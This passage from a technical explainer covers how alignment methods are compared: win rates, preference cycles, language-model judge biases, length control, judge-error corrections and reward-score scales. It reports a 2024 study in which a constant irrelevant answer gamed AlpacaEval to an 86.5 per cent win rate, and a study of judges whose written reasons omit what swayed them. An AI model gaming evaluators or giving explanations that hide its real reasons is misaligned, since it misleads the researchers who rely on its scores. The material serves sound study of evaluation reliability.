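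Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise researchers to avoid an outside reference where they can. Researchers who propose an improvement on DPO can compare the new policy directly with the DPO policy. With three policies, comparing all pairs takes three judgments per prompt, the same number as comparing each policy with an outside model. For a long leaderboard, they recommend a reference of middling strength. What counts as middling depends on the models being compared, so a good reference for 8-billion-parameter models would be a poor one for the frontier models of late 2026. The reference may also be stronger in one domain than in another, which makes in-domain and out-of-domain win rates harder to compare.

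### When preferences form a cycle

Compression makes a ranking noisy but doesn't reverse it. If preferences are non-transitive, changing the reference response can reverse the ranking even with unlimited prompts.

Suppose a judge prefers whichever summary is better on at least two of three qualities. From best to worst, the policies rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on brevity; and C, A, B on warmth. A beats B on accuracy and warmth, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and warmth. No policy is best, even though the judge applies one rule without mistakes. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) separates cycles like this from those caused by random judging errors, which a researcher would want to filter out.

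A cycle can also arise when every judge is consistent. If a third of the judges care only about accuracy, a third only about brevity and a third only about warmth, each policy can beat the next with a win rate of 67 per cent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for cycles in a single language model's choices, in which the model may use several consistent orderings at different times.

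Suppose a researcher picks one of the three policies as the fixed reference. With A as the reference, C wins 67 per cent of comparisons and B wins 33 per cent, so C looks better than B. With B as the reference, A looks better than C, and with C as the reference, B looks better than A. Each choice gives a clear ranking with a different policy first.

Win rates can violate the Bradley–Terry model even without a cycle. Under the model, the odds of winning multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and if B beats C 70 per cent of the time, they are 2.33 to 1. A should therefore beat C with odds of 3.5 to 1, or 78 per cent of the time. Real win rates can differ from this prediction and still identify the same policy as best.

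Such a miss doesn't prove that the judge is inconsistent. Suppose half the prompts are Reddit posts and half are news articles, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly within each half. A beats B on 90 per cent of the posts and 30 per cent of the articles, an average of 60. B beats C on 90 per cent of the posts and 50 per cent of the articles, an average of 70. Multiplying the odds within each half shows that A beats C on 99 per cent of the posts and 30 per cent of the articles, an average of 64. If B instead beats C on 50 per cent of the posts and 90 per cent of the articles, its average is still 70, but A now beats C 85 per cent of the time. Multiplying the odds for the overall rates of 60 and 70 per cent would predict 78 per cent in both cases.

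### How often it happens

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for these failures among 20 models on *AlpacaEval*. They showed the judge each pair of responses twice in each order and averaged the probabilities it gave for preferring one response. An average between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as a tie. For trios of models, they then counted the instructions on which the three verdicts were not transitive.

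With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the rate was 4.0 per cent for a trio with large gaps in quality and 8.5 per cent for a trio of similar models. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was between 21 and 23 per cent for every trio.

These rates include cycles and also cases where A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. When Xu and colleagues removed the tie band, the rates fell to between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo and between 0.2 and 2.0 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, no longer looked worse because much of its apparent inconsistency came from ties. It often preferred whichever response came first, and averaging over both orders turned those verdicts into scores close to 0.5, which counted as ties. Order also matters for GPT-4 Turbo. In the trio of similar models, 68 instructions gave non-transitive verdicts, and only one of them was among the 217 instructions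 on which reversing the order never changed the winner.

Later work on other judges and tasks has found more cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which uses long answers to questions and counts only full three-way cycles, found rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) sums up the literature much as Xu and colleagues do: non-transitive verdicts are common, and more so with weaker judges or closely matched items.

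*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a far higher figure of 68 per cent for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of responses that belong to any non-transitive group, with order-dependent verdicts treated as ties. Seven responses to one instruction form 35 trios, so each response has many chances to belong to such a group, and the figure can't be compared with a rate per trio.

For ranking alignment methods, cycles between whole models matter more than cycles on single instructions. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models when the judge saw each pair of responses in both orders. When they used one judgment per pair, in a random order, a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Even with both orders, the weaker failure remained, in which win rates are inconsistent in size but don't form a cycle. GPT-4 Turbo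 won 50 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore also have won 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 per cent.

The rankings varied with the reference model, even though there were no cycles. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the reference in turn, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20 per cent of the models had the same position in all of them, and any two rankings agreed on the position of 61 per cent of the models on average. This measure is strict because it counts a swap between neighbours against both models, and sampling error alone can swap closely matched ones. A researcher who ranks one method fourth and another fifth should still expect a different reference to reverse them.

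### Round-robin tournaments

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to drop the fixed reference. In a round-robin tournament, every model meets every other on every instruction, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the resulting head-to-head win rates into one score per model:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s} \sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} W_{ij}\,\log \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

Here s_i is the score of model i, and W_ij is the judge's probability of preferring model i to model j, summed over all instructions. The fit finds the scores that best match all the results together. Any cycles remain in the judge's preferences, but a single score per model can't represent them. In the example with three policies that each beat the next 67 per cent of the time, the fit gives all three the same score, which seems a fairer summary than any of the three rankings from a fixed reference.

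To test the method, Xu and colleagues compared its ranking with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The Kendall correlation rose from 63.2 per cent with *AlpacaEval*'s fixed reference to 68.4 per cent with the tournament. When both methods corrected for response length, it rose from 82.1 to 86.3 per cent, and the Spearman correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, rose from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent. The 20 models form 190 pairs, and with the length correction, the tournament reduced the number of pairs ordered differently from Chatbot Arena from 17 to 13. The length correction alone had reduced it from 35 to 17.

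The gain from comparing all pairs also depends on how bad the fixed reference was. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, comparing all pairs gave a Kendall correlation of 0.495 with the human ranking. Using a single reference gave 0.480 on average across the 22 candidate references, but only 0.324 with o3 as the reference. A sensibly chosen reference therefore gets most of the benefit with far fewer comparisons.

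Comparing every model with every other takes 190 pairings for twenty models, and adding one more model takes another 20. Xu and colleagues propose a tournament with fewer pairings, in which a new model is first compared with a random one and then, after each round, with the remaining model whose current score is closest to its own. The number of pairings for each new model grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so adding a model to a group of 20 takes 5 pairings. The agreement with human rankings was almost the same as for the full tournament. A paper comparing four or five alignment methods has at most ten pairs, so running them all is practical.

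### Professional work as the reference

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes its references from the freelance market. The test has 240 projects, such as architectural designs, animations and data analyses, each with a written brief, input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human evaluators compare the AI agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

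The resulting "automation rate" is a win rate that counts every tie as a full win. A second professional whose work exactly matched the first's would score 100 per cent, compared with 50 under *AlpacaEval*'s rule. Counting ties this way suits a question about replacing paid work, since a client doesn't need the substitute to be better.

In October 2025 the best of the six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, and the weakest had 0.8 per cent. On 240 projects, that is about six successes against two, too few to rank the agents reliably. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare the agents' work head to head, and reported the results as Elo scores, which are Bradley–Terry scores rescaled so that a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, which implies that evaluators would prefer Manus's work in about 64 per cent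 of direct comparisons between the two. ChatGPT agent was fifth by automation rate but third by Elo. The professionals, whose score was fixed at 1,000, were so far ahead that comparing the agents with them hid most of the differences between agents.

Thirteen months later, the professionals were a much more informative reference. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page on the model of that name released in November 2026, reports an automation rate of 41.3 per cent for the model, compared with 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

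The win rate rises by 19 points from Manus to Opus 5.5 and by 20 points from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2. If the Bradley–Terry model roughly holds here, the first rise corresponds to an improvement of about 2.4 score units and the second to about 1.0. Another improvement of one unit would then raise Fable 5.2's win rate to about 66 per cent.

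## Language models as judges and their errors

The Remote Labor Index uses three human evaluators for every project, but most comparisons of alignment methods use a language model, mainly because it is cheap and fast. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models, and the setup that agreed best with people cost about $0.001 per comparison. At that price, judging all 805 *AlpacaEval* prompts costs less than a dollar. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At $500 an hour and ten minutes per comparison, judging 805 prompts would cost about $67,000.

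Human evaluation is also slow. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new model typically needs weeks or months to collect enough human votes on Chatbot Arena. A developer choosing among a dozen versions of a DPO policy can't wait that long for each one.

### Agreement with people

Soumik gave each judge the same 400 pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with human labels. The judge could pick either response or call a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human label on 71.0 per cent of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4, a more expensive model, on 69.5 per cent. With 400 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 5 points, so the gap is little evidence that Gemini is the more accurate judge.

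Some of this agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that by measuring how far a judge gets from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

A is the observed agreement, and A_chance is the agreement two unrelated judges would reach by chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a kappa of 0.55, which implies chance agreement of about 36 per cent.

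People don't agree perfectly with each other either. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) cites a survey in which kappa between human evaluators ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 on subjective tasks, and a study in which people were inconsistent on about 20 per cent of pairwise comparisons. The best judges therefore seem to agree with people roughly as well as people agree with each other, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differ. Soumik's judges are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

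The judge's instructions also affect how often it agrees with people. Soumik's best results came from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. When asked only for a verdict, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with people 11.5 points less often and Gemini 2.5 Flash 7.5 points less often.

Agreement between language-model judges and humans looks much better for ranking models than for single comparisons. Dubois and colleagues compared *AlpacaEval*'s ranking of 38 models with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The Spearman correlation was 0.94, or 0.98 with the length correction explained below.

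A judge can often be wrong and still rank models well if its errors are random. Suppose it gives the right verdict on 75 per cent of pairs, regardless of who or what wrote the responses. If people prefer a policy to the reference 60 per cent of the time, its measured win rate is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55 per cent. A policy that people prefer 50 per cent of the time still has a measured win rate of 50 per cent. The measured gap between the two policies is therefore half the true gap, but their order is correct.

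A judge's errors are more harmful when they depend on the source of the response. If one alignment method produces longer answers and the judge favors long answers, the judge may rank the methods in the wrong order.

### Order of presentation

A judge reads the two responses one after the other as part of a single text, so swapping them changes the input and can change the verdict. Soumik tested for this with 50 pairs of identical responses, subtracting the share of verdicts for the second response from the share for the first. The difference was at most 0.04 for each of the five judges.

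Judges can easily recognise two identical texts as a tie, so a test that uses them can miss bias towards one position. Yagubyan instead used pairs of different answers of about equal quality, with two small OpenAI models as judges. GPT-4o-mini mostly chose whichever response came first on 21 of 29 questions, more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could be chance. Order probably matters most when the judge is weak and the responses are close in quality, as they often are when a paper compares DPO with a small variation on it. Averaging over both orders removes most of the problem.

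### Length and formatting

Longer answers often contain more of what the user wanted, so a judge may treat length as a sign of quality. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible, and compared these answers with its ordinary ones. The concise answers won 22.9 per cent of comparisons, and the detailed answers won 64.3 per cent.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate length from content in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. When they repeated each of GPT-4 Turbo's answers three times, adding length but no information, the win rate against the original answers fell below 50 per cent. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost most of their comparisons. The judge seems to reward the information that usually comes with length rather than length itself.

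Other judges differ. Soumik expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length, in such a way that an unbiased judge should have called a tie. Another 50 pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points. In the table, a score of 1 means the judge always chose the longer or the markdown version, and −1 means it always chose the other version.

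| Judge | Preference for longer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers, so a length correction built for one judge may be wrong for another. When the shorter answer was cut off partway, every judge picked the complete one at least 88 per cent of the time.

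The preference for markdown was larger for most judges. This preference would not be an error if people shared it, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while GPT-4o chose it 53 per cent of the time and the other four judges between 73 and 97 per cent. With 60 human verdicts, the human average is uncertain by about 12 points either way, so the gap between the judges and people is clear for the judges near 97 per cent and less certain for those near 73.

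Length bias matters for comparing alignment methods because the methods change how much a model writes. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuned model, before and after DPO. In the 7-billion-parameter version, DPO lengthened the average answer from 204 to 283 words and raised the *AlpacaEval* win rate from 3.6 to 8.3 per cent. When the reference answers were about as long as the model's own, the win rate rose less, from 5.8 to 9.0 per cent.

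Because all these win rates are near the bottom of the scale, Bradley–Terry scores give a better comparison. Matching lengths reduced DPO's gain in score by 47 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model, 44 per cent for the 13-billion and 33 per cent for the 70-billion. DPO improved the answers, but a good part of its apparent advantage came from comparing long answers with references of a different length.

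A judge's explanations do not reliably reveal such biases. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached invented labels to pairs of responses, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, GPT-4o chose a response 30 percentage points more often when it carried the newer date. On creative writing, the shift for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in its written reasons. Real evaluations normally hide who wrote a response and when, but a judge's explanations may also omit the influence of features it can see, such as bullet points.

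### Preference for the judge's own writing

A model's training shapes both how it writes and how it judges, so it may favour its own answers even without recognising them. One test is whether a model scores better when it judges itself. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same four competitors against GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral Large won 32.7 per cent of its comparisons when GPT-4 Turbo judged, 28.2 per cent when Claude 3 Opus judged, and 45.5 per cent when it judged itself.

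Self-preference can explain only part of that increase. Mistral Large's own win rate was 13 points higher when it was the judge than when GPT-4 Turbo was, but the win rates of the three other challengers were also 4 to 10 points higher, perhaps because Mistral Large's verdicts were less confident. All three judges ranked the five models, including GPT-4 Turbo, in the same order, with Mistral Large third.

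The gaps between those models were fairly large, so a moderate bias could not reorder them. The problem persists in newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A win rate against human-written references could therefore be too high if the policy and the judge are the same model or closely related.

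A judge may also favour a policy that is unrelated to it. If a strong model labels the preference data and later judges the test, the policy has been trained on that model's preferences. But belonging to the same family as the judge doesn't guarantee a favourable verdict. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 4 31B graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B, an older model in the same family, and from Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Gemma 4's grades put it 11.5 points behind.

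### Verdicts that change from run to run

Apart from the non-transitive verdicts described above, a language model can give different verdicts when the same question is repeated, because it usually samples its answer. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times with each judge. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts differed from the most common one, but the median was only 4 per cent for one judge and 6 per cent for the other. Most questions got the same verdict nearly every time, while a few split almost evenly.

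The judge's verdicts would probably be more stable in ordinary comparisons, because Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so some of the changes in verdict are order effects. The study covers only 29 questions. Turning off random sampling reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it, and rewording the judge's instructions changed the majority verdict in 25 per cent of the cases tested.

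Yagubyan calculates that a majority vote needs 11 repeats, on average, to match the 50-run verdict 95 per cent of the time. Repeating the judgement is useful when a single verdict matters, such as the label on a training example. It is mostly unnecessary for a win rate, because the usual standard error already includes the randomness between runs. It is usually better to spend money on ten more prompts than on ten more verdicts for the same prompt. The second version of *AlpacaEval* avoids most of this randomness by recording the judge's probability instead of a sampled verdict.

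### Length-controlled win rate

Researchers correct for length bias more often than any other bias, usually with the length-controlled win rate from Dubois and colleagues. This metric estimates what the win rate would have been if the policy's responses had been as long as the reference responses.

The first step is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts on the policy:

$$P(\text{policy wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(\alpha + \delta \tanh\!\big(\Delta_x / s\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

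Here σ is the logistic function, and α is the policy's strength relative to the reference. Δ_x is the length of the policy's response to instruction x minus the length of the reference response, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and δ measures how much length affects the verdict. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so a response that is already much longer gains little from extra text. The last term adjusts for the instruction's difficulty, γ_x, which is estimated once from all the models on the leaderboard, and ψ measures how strongly this policy's results depend on that difficulty.

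The second step is to set every length difference Δ_x to zero, which removes the middle term. The third is to average the new predictions over all N instructions:

$$\mathrm{WR}_{\mathrm{LC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sigma\big(\alpha + \psi\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose a policy has α = −0.4 and δ = 1, and its responses are always one standard deviation longer than the reference's, so the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76. Suppose the test has two instructions, with instruction terms of 0.5 and −0.5. The policy's predicted chances of winning are 70 and 47 per cent with the length term, an average of 58, and 52 and 29 per cent without it, an average of 41. The policy therefore appeared better than the reference because the judge favoured its longer answers.

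On real data, the correction narrowed the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers, raising the concise win rate from 22.9 to 41.9 per cent and lowering the detailed one from 64.3 to 51.6 per cent. A Mistral model trained with DPO and run with best-of-16 fell from 34.9 to 30.0 per cent and lost eight places on the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the reference's, rose from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent and gained 20 places.

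Papers on alignment methods still rely on this measure. For example, *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses raw and length-controlled win rates on *AlpacaEval* as the main test of a new DPO variant.

### When length control removes real quality

The regression uses only the answers' lengths, so it can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If a policy's longer answers win because they are more complete, the length term includes some of that quality, and setting the term to zero removes that part from the score.

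Hu and colleagues checked this against human verdicts. They gave GPT-4 Turbo three instructions on how to answer and compared each set of answers with its ordinary ones. The table shows the win rates.

| Instruction | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

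The raw win rate is closer than the length-controlled win rate to the human win rate in every row. People preferred the third set of answers two times out of three, but its length-controlled win rate is just below 50 per cent.

Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable, but whether this follows depends on what the win rate is for. The same model wrote all the answers in the table, so if the aim is to compare models regardless of how long they have been told to write, all three rows should be near 50 per cent. Length control brings them closer to that. The raw win rate is better for measuring which answers people would rather receive.

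The second aim is often the relevant one for alignment methods, since fuller answers may be part of what a method has taught the policy. A paper can report both win rates along with the average response length, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the correction.

Hu and colleagues instead match the lengths before judging. They had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compared each response with the reference in its band. The judge's win rates came within about one percentage point of the human ones for all three sets of answers. However, the method needs more references, and forcing an answer into a set word range may make it worse.

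Length control is also less reliable for policies that nearly always write more than the reference. To estimate the effect of length, the regression needs both long and short responses from the same policy. If every response is much longer than the reference, the data are equally consistent with a strong policy and with a judge that prefers length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that *AlpacaEval* doesn't check for this. In one of its experiments, alignment training made a Llama model's answers 1,883 characters longer on average, so the length-controlled win rate may have been inaccurate.

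### A constant answer that beat real models

In 2024 Zheng and colleagues entered a "model" in *AlpacaEval* 2.0 that gave the same irrelevant answer to every instruction. Human judges would have rejected the answer every time, but its length-controlled win rate was 86.5 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best verified real model. Its raw win rate was 76.9 per cent, so length control increased the error.

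This result shows that a high win rate does not prove that a policy answers the question at all. Ordinary *AlpacaEval* results still have some value, because their high correlation with Chatbot Arena comes from models whose developers mostly weren't trying to deceive the judge, as Zheng and colleagues were.

Zheng and colleagues called for defences against cheating, but much of the later work on judges has dealt with errors that arise without it. Soumik compared ways of instructing the judge, and other researchers have worked on correcting win rates with human labels. Neither approach is designed for responses that manipulate the judge. Reading a few dozen responses is still a good safeguard, and would have exposed the constant answer at once.

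### Correcting for the judge's error rates

If people label a sample of the comparisons, researchers can estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust the win rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes this adjustment with a formula that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests.

Let p be the true win rate, meaning the share of comparisons in which people prefer the policy's response. Let a be the probability that the judge also picks the policy's response when people prefer it, and b the probability that the judge picks the reference when people prefer the reference. The judge's verdicts for the policy come from two sources. In a share p of comparisons the policy deserves to win, and the judge gets a fraction a of these right. In the remaining 1 − p the reference deserves to win, but the judge wrongly picks the policy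 in a fraction 1 − b of them. The observed win rate w is therefore, on average,

$$w = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

Collecting the terms that contain p gives w = p(a + b − 1) + (1 − b), and solving for p gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{w + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

Lee and colleagues use a = 0.9 and b = 0.7 as an example. If the true win rate is 60 per cent, the observed rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66 per cent, and the formula recovers the true rate as (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 60 per cent. A true win rate of 50 per cent would appear as 60 per cent. This judge overstates any win rate below 75 per cent and understates any above it, and a true difference of 10 points between two policies appears as 6.

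The correction adds uncertainty, since a and b are estimates too. Its standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{a+b-1}\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n} + \frac{(1-p)^2\,b(1-b)}{m_0} + \frac{p^2\,a(1-a)}{m_1}}$$

where n is the number of comparisons the judge made without human labels. Among the labelled pairs, m₁ is the number in which people preferred the policy and m₀ the number in which they preferred the reference.

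With 805 judged prompts, 100 labelled pairs of each kind and a true win rate of 60 per cent, the corrected win rate has a standard error of 5.1 points. An unlimited number of judged prompts would reduce this only to 4.3 points. Estimating the win rate from 200 random human labels, without the judge, would give a standard error of 3.5 points.

If the judge's accuracy rates a and b are equal, both must be at least 0.85 for the corrected win rate to be more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges met their condition on Chatbot Arena comparisons, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on *AlpacaEval*. In their tests on Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the bias for all six models, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is far too wide to separate two similar alignment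 methods.

### What the correction assumes

The formula treats the human label as the truth, so it needs a rule for cases where people disagree. Its basic form does not handle ties. It also requires a + b to be greater than 1, which means the judge must do better than guessing.

The most doubtful assumption is that a and b are the same in the labelled sample as in the comparisons being corrected. Lee and colleagues show that the labelled sample can contain a different share of wins, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. But the biases described above can change those rates. A judge biased towards markdown, for example, will have a higher a and a lower b for a policy that uses a lot of it. The error rates may also differ between Reddit posts and news articles, so labels from one domain may not correct a win rate in another.

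Researchers may be tempted to estimate a and b once and use them for every policy, because human labels are expensive. This can't improve a ranking. If two policies share the same a and b, the difference between their corrected win rates is

$$p_1 - p_2 = \frac{w_1 - w_2}{a + b - 1}$$

which always has the same sign as the observed difference. If the judge put the wrong policy first, the correction leaves it first and makes its lead look larger.

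Fiedler found a case in the biology test where correcting for judge error made the estimate worse. The judges in this test marked answers as right or wrong, and the same formula applies. Gemma 3's true lead over Qwen 2.5 was 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as judge, the raw marks put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 points, and the correction with shared error rates put it behind by 33.0 (95 per cent interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge was much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers. Its a + b − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect marking, was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen.

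Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them:

$$\hat p = \bar h + \lambda\,(w_{\text{test}} - w_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here h̄ is the policy's win rate according to people on the labelled sample, and the bracket is the judge's win rate on the test prompts minus its win rate on the labelled ones. The weight λ is close to 0 for a poor judge, so the estimate then relies mostly on the human labels. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but its estimated lead of 14.9 points was too large, and the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points still did not contain the true value.

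PPI++ needs human labels for every policy, so a paper that compares five alignment methods in two domains needs ten labelled samples. Fiedler advises using such labels to check a + b − 1 for each model before trusting any correction, and making weaker claims if the values are low or differ clearly between models. To reduce the labelling needed, Unell and colleagues draw 20 random subsets and have people label the one on which the judge's agreement with other models best matches its agreement on the full set. This cut the labels needed by 32.5 per cent, but they tested it on correlations between judge and human scores, not on a and b.

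## What a reward score measures

A reward model scores one response at a time, so the score doesn't depend on the quality of a competing response or on which response comes first. But a score of 2.1 means little on its own, because preference training doesn't determine the scale's zero point.

### What training leaves open

The training loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding the same number c(x) to every score for a prompt x leaves the loss unchanged.

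Suppose one reward model gives two summaries of the first-date post scores of 1.2 and 0.2, and another gives them 8.2 and 7.2. Both models predict that a judge will prefer the first summary 73 per cent of the time. They have the same training loss and accuracy on held-out pairs, and more preference data would not show which scale is right.

Suppose a policy has a mean score of 2.1 on Reddit posts and 0.4 on news articles. The policy may be worse at summarising news, it may be equally good with c(x) 1.7 lower for news articles, or it may be better on news with c(x) lower still. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

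In practice, the unit of a reward score also varies between models, although in theory the data fix it, since a lead of 1 point always means a 73 per cent preference. Azar and colleagues point out that if every recorded judge prefers the same response, the best-fitting difference between the scores is infinite. Such unanimity can easily occur by chance when the true preference is 80 per cent and there are only a few labels. Real reward models produce a finite difference, which depends on how their developers trained them. On one measure of occupational bias, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports an average of 26.975 for one reward model and 0.002 for another, and attributes the contrast to their different scales.

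### What the prompt-level part contains

The loss doesn't determine c(x), but a trained reward model's scores are still partly predictable from the prompt. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of five language models and averaged their scores. They then predicted each average from the prompt alone with a linear model. For one reward model, the predictions explained between 46 and 59 per cent of the variation on held-out prompts, depending on the language model. They suggest that reward models may learn a single scale because their training data contain many prompts with only a few responses each, but they call this speculation.

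Some of the variation in reward scores has little to do with quality. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined six reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness. Differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in reward scores, but almost none of the variation in human ratings.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) isolates one cause by scoring the same response under two prompts that differ only in a demographic detail. Responses written for the white version of a prompt scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the black version, and responses written for the black version also scored higher under the white version, by 0.153. If both sets of responses get an equal bonus for matching their own prompt, that bonus is 0.089, and the remaining 0.242 of the first difference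 comes from the prompt. A test set with different users could therefore raise or lower a policy's mean score even if its responses stayed the same.

The prompt-level part can also carry useful information. On the older HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings do vary between prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled four responses to each of 378 prompts and kept the 30 per cent with the highest scores. The kept responses had an average human rating between 3.20 and 3.33 out of 4, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. When they first subtracted the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt, the average rating of the kept responses was 0.07 to 0.33 lower. The subtraction had removed some of the information about which prompts had better responses.

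Raw mean reward scores aren't comparable between datasets. A score threshold that kept 30 per cent of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 per cent on the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same threshold kept 46 to 60 per cent for five of the six reward models. HelpSteer2's responses may be better, but the scores can't show how much of the increase is due to better responses.

Developers can determine c(x) by training on absolute ratings as well as comparisons. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with and without each prompt's average human rating as a target. At 1.7 billion parameters, including the target raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118, but the model trained without it correctly ordered slightly more pairs of responses to the same prompt (76.1 per cent against 75.3). The usual accuracy test for reward models measures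 this ordering, so it wouldn't detect the improvement in ratings.

### Subtracting a reference score

For models trained only on comparisons, the repair is to score a reference response y₀ to the same prompt and subtract:

$$d(x) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)$$

The constant c(x) appears in both scores and cancels. Suppose the reference summaries average 1.5 on Reddit posts and −0.6 on news articles. The policy that scored 2.1 and 0.4 then scores 0.6 above the reference on Reddit and 1.0 above it on news, although its raw score is lower on news.

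In *Users as Annotators* (2025), for example, the base model had a mean reward of −5.47 on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and −8.39 on prompts from HelpSteer3. DPO training on each dataset raised these scores to −3.59 and −6.56. The model trained on HelpSteer3 still scored lower than the base model had on UltraFeedback, but the two gains were almost the same, at 1.88 and 1.83.

Researchers can subtract the references' average score after scoring everything, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. They need a new average for each set of prompts. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the Reddit references to 0, but this doesn't set a zero point for news.

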